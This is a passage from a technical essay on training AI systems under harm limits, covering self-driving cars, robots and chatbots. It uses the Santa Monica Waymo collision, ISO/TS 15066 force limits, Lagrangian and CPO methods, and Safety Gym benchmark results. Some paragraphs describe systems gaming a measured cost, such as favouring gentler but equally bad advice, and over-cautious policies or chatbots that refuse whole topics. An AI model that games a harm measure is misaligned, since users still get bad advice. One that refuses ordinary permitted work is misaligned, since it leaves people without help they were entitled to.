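Suppose the car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which are round figures for quick software on a dry road. It must then stay below about 5.6 metres per second (12.5 mph) if D is 5 metres, or 8.8 metres per second (20 mph) if D is 10 metres. The calculation treats the person as already in the car's path when first visible, so it is somewhat cautious if the person is still a step or two away from it.

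Engineers already use rules of this kind. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an automatic driver that produces training examples. It slows gently to 4 metres per second (9 mph) before reaching an obstruction that might hide a pedestrian. If someone appears, it allows half a second to react and can then brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, so it could stop within 3 metres. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a planner revises its route every 0.2 seconds and keeps an emergency stop available in case a hidden vehicle appears. In a simulation with a stationary vehicle just beyond the crest of a hill, a version that considered only the vehicles in view could not stop in time, while the full version slowed down before the crest.

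### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo, which was going 17 mph, braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before that spot. The board has not yet determined the cause.

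According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the human would have reacted about 0.3 seconds later than the car, which is plausible.

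But the comparison takes the approach speed for granted. With the response and braking assumed above, a car needs about 7.9 metres to stop from 17 mph. Neither the safety board nor Waymo gives the distance at which the girl came into view, but we can still roughly compare speeds, because braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253. Stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15², or 225, and the car also covers less ground while reacting. So a car going 2 mph slower, at 15 mph, would have stopped short of her if it had first detected her at the same distance and had reacted and braked as well as the Waymo did. This is an illustration that assumes steady braking, and the investigators may find that the details were different.

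In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given that it was drop-off time and children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. The investigation will cover how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including their speed. NHTSA has also asked how Waymo maps school zones and how its cars recognise groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

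Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of drop-off or taking another route. Waymo (2026) moved in that direction in June when it introduced ReD, a new model of a competent driver. Waymo's established model deals with when a person might react to a threat, whereas ReD can also show how a driver would anticipate the threat and avoid it. Applying ReD to Santa Monica would be a fairer test than the 14 mph figure, but the announcement doesn't do this.

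NHTSA calls the SUV double-parked, but the safety board, which had video, says it was in a queue at a stop sign. A limit that slowed the car only beside parked vehicles would not have applied to the queue.

### Distance and force around a robot

ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, gives two kinds of limit for machines that work near people. Its contents are now part of ISO's main standard for industrial robots, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. One kind keeps the robot far enough away to stop before anyone reaches it. In simplified form, the required separation is

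S = w(T₁ + T₂) + rT₁ + R + M

where w is the person's speed, r is the robot's speed, T₁ is the time the robot takes to react, T₂ is the time it takes to stop, R is the distance it covers while stopping, and M is a margin for sensor error and for an arm reaching past the edge of the detection area.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption in machine safety, and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes 0.3 seconds to stop. Before the robot stops, the person covers 0.64 metres, and the robot covers 0.1 metres while reacting and 0.15 metres while braking steadily. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the required separation is 1.19 metres. Over half of this comes from the person's movement, so slowing the robot helps less than one might expect. A child running towards the robot would need more room.

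A robot that hands someone a cup can't stay 1.19 metres away. For contact, the specification limits force and pressure for different parts of the body. It allows 140 newtons on the chest if the robot is pressing steadily and twice that for a brief blow. Engineers convert the force limit into a speed by treating the body as a spring:

v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1/(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of that part of the body, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the body part and the robot. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If m₂ is 66 kilograms, the mass of an average humanoid robot, the highest permitted speed is about 0.35 metres per second, roughly a quarter of walking pace. The rigid robot in the toppling example hit the floor at 6.9 metres per second, about twenty times as fast.

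These limits are in physical units, but they also depend on a judgement about how much pain is acceptable and to whom. They are based on the point at which healthy adult volunteers began to feel pain, so they may well be too high for a toddler or a frail person. Even a controller that checks the force on its sensors at every step can't confirm that the limit suits the person it is touching.

### Scoring a conversation

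Developers of dialogue systems list categories of harm, such as encouraging self-harm or giving dangerous medical advice. No sensor measures the harm in a reply, so developers use a *classifier*, a program trained on examples that people labelled, to score each reply between 0 and 1 in each category. The software blocks any reply that scores above a threshold the developers choose. Developers can also train a model to supply such a score as a cost during RL. Wachi and colleagues call reducing harm in language models an emerging and crucial use of safe RL.

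The harm score for a chatbot's reply predicts how people would judge that reply. A score of 0.8 means, at best, an 80% chance that raters would object, not an 80% chance that the user will come to harm. Raters may disagree about whether a reply is supportive or manipulative, and no instrument can settle the question. Laboratories that measure a car's speed, by contrast, will agree closely, and can check their instruments if they don't. The same reply can also be reclassified as harmful if the company rewrites its definition of medical advice.

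Context makes this harder. A schedule for reducing a seizure medicine could help a patient whose doctor has asked her to reduce it, but it could kill someone in the situation Bowen Wan's parents describe. The words may be identical in both cases, and the conversation may not include the fact that distinguishes them.

Harmful replies are also rare, so most of the replies that even a good classifier blocks can be harmless. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million replies, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked replies would be harmless. Raising the threshold for blocking would let through more harmless replies, but also more harmful ones.

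A limit on single replies works poorly for harm that builds up over many replies. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of feeding a delusion, and the chances are independent, someone who receives 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of getting at least one that does. In other cases, the harm may come from hundreds of mildly flattering replies, none of which exceeds the limit.

Adding up the scores over a conversation, as the expected-total form does, catches some of this, but it also penalises people for talking a lot. Two hundred replies that each score 0.1 for fostering dependence add up to 20, but so do a thousand homework answers that score 0.02 each because the classifier is never quite certain. Somebody would have to judge the whole conversation, and for dependence probably several weeks of conversations, so the company would have to keep and read more of what people tell the chatbot in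 private. Enforcing the limit on harm would then conflict with limiting intrusion into users' privacy.

### When the limit itself is wrong

A limit can be too loose even when the system obeys it. The Waymo in Santa Monica, for example, was 8 mph under the posted limit. Companies also have a reason to set thresholds that their product already meets, since stricter ones would delay its release.

Limits that are too strict cause harm as well as inconvenience. If a car keeps 43 metres behind the vehicle ahead in heavy traffic, other drivers will pull into the space, and the car will have to brake again each time. Similarly, a chatbot might refuse every question about medicines, a failure that already belongs on the hazard list. In RL, an overly strict limit can also leave only useless policies to choose from during training, such as one that never moves the robot. Engineers under pressure to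 make the product work may then relax the limit more than necessary.

A limit on the wrong quantity is the hardest failure to notice. A robot can pour hot water over someone's hand without exceeding any limit on force. RL makes this worse because a system can game the measured cost as well as the reward. If blunt encouragement of a bad decision has a measured cost of 0.7 and a gentler version has 0.3, training will favour the gentler version, even though the advice is just as bad.

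Designers can eventually tell from injuries that a limit is too loose, and from complaints and stalled cars that it is too strict. But if the limit is on the wrong quantity, a system can always stay within it and still cause harm. Designers therefore need a separate measure of harm, such as injury reports or interviews with users, that was not used in training.

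## Training a policy under a limit on harm

Once designers have a cost and a threshold, they need a training procedure that takes both into account. Written out in full, the task in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit, written ξ in the earlier formulas.

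### Two ways to merge

Suppose a merging car can choose between a fast manoeuvre that earns a reward of 10 and a slow one that earns 7. The cost is 1 if the driver behind has to brake hard, which happens in 4% of fast merges and 1% of slow ones. The designers have set the limit at 2%.

A car that always merges fast exceeds the limit of 0.02 on expected cost, while one that always merges slowly reaches only half of it. If the car merges fast with probability p, its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.03p and its expected reward is 7 + 3p. To stay within the limit, p can be at most 1/3, which gives an expected reward of 8.

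The best policy here is therefore random. In an ordinary MDP, at least one best policy always takes the same action in a given state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* (Wei, 2026) attributes the difference to the Bellman optimality equation, which lets ordinary RL choose the best action in each state separately and has no equivalent under a constraint.

When there are few states and the probabilities of moving between them are known, a computer can find the right mixture directly. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the computer solves for how often the policy takes each action in each state. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies, so the task becomes a linear programme, a standard type of problem that software solves exactly. This method doesn't work for cars and robots because they have far too many states.

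The limit holds only on average. Out of 900 merges, the 300 fast ones cause 12 cases of hard braking and the 600 slow ones cause 6, for a total of 18, which is exactly the 2% limit. But a driver who meets a fast merge faces a 4% risk, twice the limit. If the car merged fast at one ramp that accounts for a third of its merges and slowly everywhere else, the average would be the same, but the people who use that ramp would bear most of the risk.

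### Why the right penalty is hard to guess

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty λ for each unit of cost and train on the result, r − λc. The fast merge then scores 10 − 0.04λ and the slow one 7 − 0.01λ, which are equal when λ is 100. With a penalty of 99, the trained car always merges fast, at twice the permitted cost. With 101, it always merges slowly and earns one point less reward than the one-third mixture would. At 100, both manoeuvres score 6, so the training objective doesn't favour that mixture over any other.

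A designer could work out the figure of 100 only by already knowing the reward and harm each manoeuvre brings, which is what the car has to learn. More generally, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can check before training whether a given penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, showed how narrow the useful range can be. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1 it spent a great deal of time outside the safe area, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

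The number 100 is still useful because it is the rate at which the car's expected reward increases as the limit rises. Raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.021 would add 0.1 to the expected reward. A company could start from that figure when deciding whether a limit is worth the lost performance.

### Letting training find the price

The Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, adjusts the penalty during training. It uses the expression

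L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

and the penalty λ is now called the multiplier. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the multiplier, never below zero, that makes it as small as possible. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy acts for a batch of steps, often 20,000 or more, while the software records rewards and costs.
2. Two further networks estimate, for each action, how much more reward and how much more cost it leads to than the policy's average choice in the same state.
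3. The training procedure subtracts λ times the extra cost from the extra reward, and makes actions with a high result more likely.
4. It raises the multiplier if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below: λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)), where α sets the size of the adjustment.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Lagrange multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. Developers train language models the same way, with the constraint limiting a learned harm score.

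In the merging example, this method can leave the car switching back and forth between fast and slow merging. Suppose that α is 600, the multiplier starts at 0, and the car switches fully to whichever manoeuvre is worth more. At first it merges fast, its cost is 0.02 above the limit, and the multiplier rises by 12 each round. After eight rounds the multiplier is 96, and fast merging is still worth more. The ninth round raises it to 108, so the car switches to slow merging. Its cost is now 0.01 below the limit, so the multiplier falls to 102 and then to 96, and the car goes back to merging fast.

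Training then repeats a cycle of one fast round and two slow ones. Averaged over the cycle, the car merges fast a third of the time, as it should. But no single version of the policy does so, and an engineer who stopped training in the wrong round would release a car that always merges fast. Harm was also twice the limit in each of the first nine rounds.

Neural networks change more gradually than this imaginary car, so the swings are smaller but still occur. In the experiments by Achiam and colleagues, a Lagrangian method kept the four-legged robot roughly within its limit until the robot learned to run, around the 350th update. Running made violations much more rewarding, and they jumped before the multiplier had risen enough to discourage them.

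### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy within or close to the limit. At each update, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is at most d and whose choices differ from the old policy's by at most a small amount δ. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the old policy visits. CPO calculates a new multiplier at each update instead of adjusting the previous one. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

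The small steps are what make a proof possible. Data from the old policy can predict the new one's cost reasonably well if the two behave alike. Achiam and colleagues proved that after each update

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost under the old policy. The second term is the worst possible overshoot. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, which are common settings, it equals about 1,400ε. If the cost of a step is at most 1, a run's discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound tells a designer nothing once ε reaches about 0.07.

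The bound limits only the expected cost, so the cost of a single run can be far higher. It also assumes exact estimates and an exact solution to each update, whereas the practical algorithm simplifies the problem and estimates costs from samples. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by training a model to predict whether the robot was about to enter an unsafe state and counting its prediction as extra cost. In their simulations, CPO kept close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected.

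Theorists have proved stronger results for problems small enough to list every state. Wei describes Triple-Q, an algorithm that keeps a running tally of past violations and deliberately overestimates harm, with a proof of zero constraint violation. No comparable proof covers the neural networks that drive cars or control robots.

### How often the methods meet the limit

*Safety Gym*, released by Ray and colleagues at OpenAI in 2019, gave researchers a common set of tests. In its 18 constrained tasks, a simulated robot has to reach a target, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The robots are a simple sliding point, a wheeled car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. The layout changes in every run, so a robot can't memorise a route. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000.

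The scores below compare constrained methods with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small, and with its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Each score is an average over all 18 tasks, given as a percentage of the score of PPO trained with no limit on harm.

| Method | Reward | Final cost in excess of the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
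|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but only by exceeding the limit on nearly every task. This contradicted the 2017 results. Achiam worked on both studies, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Ray and colleagues attribute it to approximation errors on harder tasks. They also left out CPO's learned prediction of unsafe states, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original algorithm.

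A robot that met this limit throughout training could still do a lot of harm. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000 would add up to 250,000. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so its total would be 2.5 million.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the tests and kept the cost limit of 25. In six tasks where a robot earns more reward by moving faster but has to obey a speed limit, PPO with a multiplier cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%. It ended within the cost limit in five of the six.

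Navigating around obstacles was much harder. On the 20 navigation tasks in the main comparison, PPO with a multiplier ended within the limit in 14 and earned on average about 36% of the unconstrained reward. CPO ended within the limit in 8. Each figure comes from only ten test runs, so a result close to the limit could easily have fallen on the other side of it.

In half of the 14 successes, the robot earned less than 15% of the unconstrained reward, so it stayed safe mostly by achieving very little. One robot, a racing car that had to push a box, finished with a negative score. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that scores can fall below zero because these tasks deduct points for moving away from the target.

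Newer work still relies heavily on these tests. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that two established constrained methods earned more reward than its own method on some navigation tasks but never found a policy within the limit. The experiments in *CORMA* (2026) impose two or three limits at once, including both a minimum and a maximum speed, so a policy cannot stay safe by standing still. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) instead uses practical planning problems from operations research and records costs separately from rewards.

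*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on HASARD, a newer benchmark in which the policy sees only first-person images. Its method earned more average reward than the human baseline while staying within the cost limit in 6 of 18 combinations of task and difficulty. In four of those six, its average cost was also lower than the baseline's. Yu, Song and colleagues believe this is the first report of beating the baseline on both reward and cost in several HASARD settings. In the other 12 settings, the method did not earn more than the baseline.

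All of these results come from simulators that report every unsafe step exactly. Ji and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to complex real settings, and that their tests leave out constraints specific to working with people. A household robot would have to estimate from its own sensors whether a step was unsafe.

### Recognising a failed run

An oscillating multiplier is easy to spot in the training records because cost swings above and below the limit, and the multiplier rises and falls slightly after it. The usual cause is a step size α that is too large, but a small α makes the multiplier too slow to respond, as it was when the four-legged robot learned to run. Yu and colleagues identify a deeper difficulty. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from zero to the maximum allowed value as cost crosses the limit.

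In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel adapted a remedy from industrial controllers. Their version of the multiplier also responds to how large the current excess is and how fast the cost is changing, so it can start to act before the excess has built up. Ji and colleagues found that this led to fewer badly unsafe periods during training. But in their final tests, the method met the limit in only 9 of the 20 navigation tasks, compared with 14 for the plain multiplier.

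*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats unexplained changes in cost as a disturbance to estimate and cancel. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. On eight simulated tasks, this method had fewer violations during training than the methods it was compared with.

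Over-caution is easier to miss because the cost record looks excellent. The signs are a cost far below the limit, a reward close to zero and a multiplier that rose early in training. In the clearest case, the Doggo robot learned to run without a limit, but with a multiplier it earned only 0% to 5% of the unconstrained reward. This comparison is a useful check because it shows that the robot could do the task and that the obstacle was the limit or the way the algorithm enforced it. Starting with a lower multiplier gives the robot more freedom to learn but permits more violations early on.

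Training failures are hardest to detect when harm is too rare to learn from. Suppose a policy causes a serious crash once in a million steps, and the limit is one in ten million. About 98% of batches of 20,000 steps will contain no crash, so the measured crash rate is zero and the multiplier drifts down. When a batch does contain a crash, the measured rate is 500 times the limit and the multiplier jumps. These errors may average out over thousands of batches, but the batches without a crash give no information about which actions lead to crashes. The measured crash rate typically stays at zero with a few isolated spikes, which can easily be mistaken for the record of a safe policy.

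Designers can instead count near misses, such as following another car too closely, as harm, because these happen often enough to learn from. This works only to the extent that near misses predict crashes, and it still requires unsafe experience. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods, which discard old data after each update, have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that, learning this way in the real world, would have to bump into a post to learn not to.

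## Choosing where the trial and error happens

A self-driving car can learn to avoid posts by hitting them in a simulator, where collisions cause no physical damage. Designers can also train a system on recordings, on the real machine with a person ready to take over, or in live use with the public. Most projects combine several of these methods because each lacks something that another provides.

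| Where the system learns | What it risks | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing during training, though a fault may appear only after release | Computing, especially to draw camera images, and the work of building the simulator | Whatever the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Recorded data | Nothing during training | Collecting and labelling the recordings | What would have happened if the system had acted differently, and most rare emergencies |
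| The real machine, with a person ready to take over | Damage to the machine and its surroundings, and injury to the operator or bystanders | Constant attention, resetting the scene after each attempt, and wear | Situations too dangerous to set up, or too fast for a person to interrupt |
| Live service | Harm to people who never agreed to take part | Little per attempt, but earlier tests no longer describe the system in use | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

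### What recordings leave out

Companies usually train driving models on recordings first, because they already have so many. In *behaviour cloning*, a network learns to reproduce what a human driver did in each recorded situation. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a policy can't do better than the driver it copies, and that it may learn coincidences in the data that had nothing to do with the driver's reasons. Recordings also contain few emergencies. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing training scenes by how much they can teach the model, since more hours of ordinary driving soon add very little.

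The deeper problem is that small mistakes accumulate. As *π*0.6* explains, a robot that puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place is then in a situation the recordings don't cover, so its next mistake is likely to be bigger. Suppose a driving policy makes ten decisions a second and has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each one. If it always recovers at once, about 1 decision in 1,000 will be bad. If it never recovers, because the recordings contain no recoveries to copy, about 1 in 20 will be bad over ten seconds and about 1 in 4 over a minute.

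An *open-loop* test can't detect this. It presents recorded situations one at a time and compares the system's choice with the human driver's, so a mistake never affects what comes next. In a *closed-loop* test, each situation follows from the system's own previous actions. *OPTED* reports that the two tests gave opposite results for a camera-based driving model called LTFv6. After extra behaviour cloning, its planned paths were on average 0.60 metres from the human driver's over three seconds, down from 4.34 metres. But its closed-loop score in simulation fell from 26.5 to 12.8 out of 100.

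Open-loop scores can also be too harsh, because they often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side (*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They are still useful for comparing versions of one model. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes work at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as models in one family got larger, although this relationship did not hold between families.

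### Why simulated traffic has to react

A simulator can respond to the car being trained but replay all other traffic from a recording. Suppose that in the recording the car and another car 20 metres behind it both drove at 20 metres per second. If the policy slows to 15 metres per second for a hazard, the replayed car behind doesn't brake and hits it four seconds later. In RL, that crash penalises the policy for slowing down. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video in which the traffic moves but is "completely indifferent to your actions".

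Driving benchmarks differ in how much they respond to the policy's actions. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the first version of NAVSIM lets a policy plan only once and then simulates that plan for a few seconds, while Bench2Drive lets it drive a whole route among cars that react. The simulator in *OPTED* falls in between. It redraws the camera view from the car's new position, but it replays the other traffic for 20 seconds. Because the replayed traffic can't react to the car, *OPTED* counts only front and side impacts as the car's fault.

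A policy can also learn bad habits from simulated traffic that reacts unrealistically. If the other drivers always brake to let the car in, the policy will learn to push in. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists the usual ways to control the other vehicles: replay of recorded traffic, simple rules for following and changing lanes, and models learned from data. A learned model that imitates recordings well may still fail to react to a car that departs from them. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests for this failure.

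Chatbot training has a similar gap. Mistakes can compound in a conversation because the user's next message depends on the last reply. *π*0.6* says compounding mistakes are a smaller problem for language models because their output is static, but this is true only of a single answer. A company that rates replies to recorded prompts one at a time is working in open loop, so it won't see how a user changes after a month of flattering answers.

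### Waymo's inner and outer loops

Waymo organises its training around three systems. The Driver chooses the car's path, the Simulator creates road scenes and other road users, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Each begins as a large model, which then trains a smaller, faster one for everyday use.

In the inner loop, the Driver learns by RL in the Simulator, and the Critic supplies some of the feedback. In the outer loop, the company learns from its cars on public roads. Suppose a car edges past a stopped school bus. The steps are:

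1. The Critic flags the event in the driving records.
2. Waymo generates a better alternative, such as waiting, and trains the Driver on it.
3. The new Driver repeats the situation in the Simulator, and the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety framework finds no unreasonable risk.

The cars drive millions of real miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones, so almost all the trial and error happens in simulation, where it can't hurt anyone. The Driver doesn't try random actions on the street, and the onboard layer still checks its plans.

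All three systems may share the same errors because they come from the same underlying model. If that model can't recognise a thin cable stretched across a road, the Driver may not avoid it, the Simulator may never include it and the Critic may not flag the result. Real driving provides a check, because a cable that breaks a windscreen leaves evidence that doesn't depend on the model. Waymo says that no amount of simulation or driving with a test driver can replace miles with nobody at the wheel. The claim favours Waymo, which has more of those miles than its rivals, but the company is right that a human supervisor may resolve a situation before anyone learns what the car would have done.

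### Practising where it is cheap

Waymo can run billions of simulated miles. For developers with less computing power, *OPTED* avoids most of the computation of rendering camera images by splitting the job between a teacher and a student. The teacher is a small policy that receives the exact map and the positions of nearby vehicles instead of images. A real car would have to work these out from its sensors. RL rewards the teacher for progress along the route and penalises collisions and leaving the road. A collision doesn't end the run, so the teacher also learns to recover. It first practised on 22 million short drives, which took about a day on one graphics card.

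The student drives from camera images. From each position it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake, the teacher continues the drive and the student learns to copy the teacher's path. On 441 unseen scenes, this training raised the score of one model, LTFv6, from 26.5 to 41.8 and that of another, VaVAM, from 3.9 to 37.1. In a separate experiment without images, a student needed 6,800 practice drives to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while ordinary RL needed 6.2 million.

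Most of the gain behind the 9.5 came from getting used to the simulator's images and roads, since behaviour cloning on the same scenes had already taken VaVAM to 25.2. On a private set of scenes, the two models improved by 1.3 and 5.3 times. After training, they still caused a collision or left the road about every 430 and 250 metres respectively. The share of scenes in which LTFv6 caused a collision rose from 10.2% to 23.4%. Each run ends at the first failure, and the retrained car drove further before failing, so *OPTED* estimates that the distance between collisions was about the same as before. LTFv6's higher score came more from staying on the road than from avoiding other cars.

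Training can also focus on the moments when an expert has to take over from the model. In Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Learning from Mistakes*, a model called TakeVLA drives in the CARLA simulator while an expert program monitors it. The expert takes control for 2.5 seconds if the model fails for half a second to slow behind another car, if a collision is less than a second away at current speeds, or if the model gets stuck. The model then learns from the expert's driving and from a written warning attached to the second before each takeover. Finally, the software rebuilds the scene and the model practises with RL, trying eight responses at a time over two simulated seconds. It is rewarded for responses that stay near the expert's path and avoid a collision.

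After three rounds, the driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 84.79 to 89.72, and the share of routes completed without a violation rose from 64.84% to 73.73%. Average time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody changes speed, rose by 11.76% to about 8.1 seconds. In the first round, copying the expert and learning from the warnings added 2.46 points, while RL in the rebuilt scenes added 0.54. The model did best when a fifth of its training examples came from takeovers, and worst when all of them did.

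The expert here was a rule-based program that could read the simulator's exact state. A human safety driver can't see through a parked van and will sometimes take over late or for no good reason, so takeovers on real roads would be worse examples to learn from. The other cars in the rebuilt scenes also repeat their recorded movements without reacting to the car being trained, though this matters less over two seconds than over 20.

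Huang and colleagues reduce the need for crashes more directly. During training, an AI model that understands images and text judges how dangerous each scene looks, so the reward can fall before the car hits anything. That model takes half a second or more to answer, which is too slow for driving, so the finished policy runs without it. In CARLA, the average severity of collisions was 1.75 kilometres per hour, compared with 10.09 for the strongest earlier method of this type. The policy still had few collisions when the researchers removed the penalty for crashing, which suggests that it had learned from the model's danger judgements.

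### Real robots with a person at the controls

Robots do more of their learning on real hardware, partly because cloth, liquids and sticky cardboard are hard to simulate. Many now use *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

*π*0.6* describes a typical cycle. The robot attempts the task, an operator may take over by remote control to show how to recover from a mistake, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure. A second model learns to predict how much longer the task will take. An action counts as good if it improves this prediction more than expected, so the robot can learn from its failures as well as from the corrections. For box assembly, each round used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections. T-shirt folding used 300 attempts, all without corrections. The final success rate was above 90%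 on every task except folding a varied pile of laundry, and the failure rate on the hardest tasks roughly halved. In a test built around one known mistake, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%.

This takes a lot of human time. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting computer memory and folding a towel. With an established method, HiL-SERL, the operator steered for 34.3% of all steps. They added a model that detects when the robot has stopped making progress and guides it back to a promising position. This cut the operator's share to 14.6%, while the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. The higher success rate could easily be luck, since it amounts to seven more successes in 100 test attempts. The evidence for the saving in human effort is much stronger, because the saving appeared in all five tasks.

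However, the new model reacts to lack of progress, not to danger. An operator who steps in less often may also be slower to notice when something goes wrong. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) lists fatigue, delay and expense among the drawbacks of relying on constant vigilance.

Human corrections are not always good training examples. *BEE* (2026) treats them as reliable for some directions of movement and noisy for others, and it had the highest success rate and fewest interventions on all three of its real-world tasks. *Q-OIL* (2026) also allows for inconsistent corrections, and reports success rates 10–50% higher with almost 30% less human effort. Handing over control can also cause problems on complicated machines. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoids, cites work in which a robot hand jumped abruptly because the robot's pose did not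 match the operator's.

### Task success and violations

Success rates don't show how often a robot knocked something over on the way. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts safety violations and uses the Lagrangian method to limit them while training a vision-language-action model in 150,000 varied simulated homes. The violations include getting stuck in corners, hitting an obstacle that has gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects and touching dangerous equipment. Each one counts as 1 toward the limit. The comparison method, FLaRe, also uses RL but has no safety limit.

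| Task | FLaRe: success | FLaRe: violation cost | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.4 | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 7.1 | 92.8% | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 43.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Violations fell by more than 80% on each task with no loss of success, a much better trade-off than the Lagrangian methods achieved in *Safety Gym*. One likely reason is that the model could already do the tasks before safety training began. But a robot that averages eight violations per fetching trip is not ready for home use. The cost figure also has no meaning outside this test environment, as *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) points out, so it can't be compared with figures for other robots.

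*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tested SafeVLA under a stricter rule, which counts an attempt as a success only if it has no violations. SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of attempts to find an object and 34% of attempts to fetch one. The test conditions may have differed in other ways, but the violation costs were similar to those in the original tests, so many of the original successes probably included at least one violation.

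Tayal and Nambi's own method estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is. If it can, the method trains it only to earn reward, and otherwise only to get back to safety. This raised the two success rates to 68% and 49%, and cut violation cost by an average of 57% across five simulated tasks. The safety signal came from an AI model that scored camera images for things like closeness to obstacles and room to manoeuvre, so the method doesn't need a simulator that reports every unsafe step. However, smaller scoring models failed on rare scenes, which matter most. Tayal and Nambi have not yet validated the method on physical robots.

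### The simulation gap

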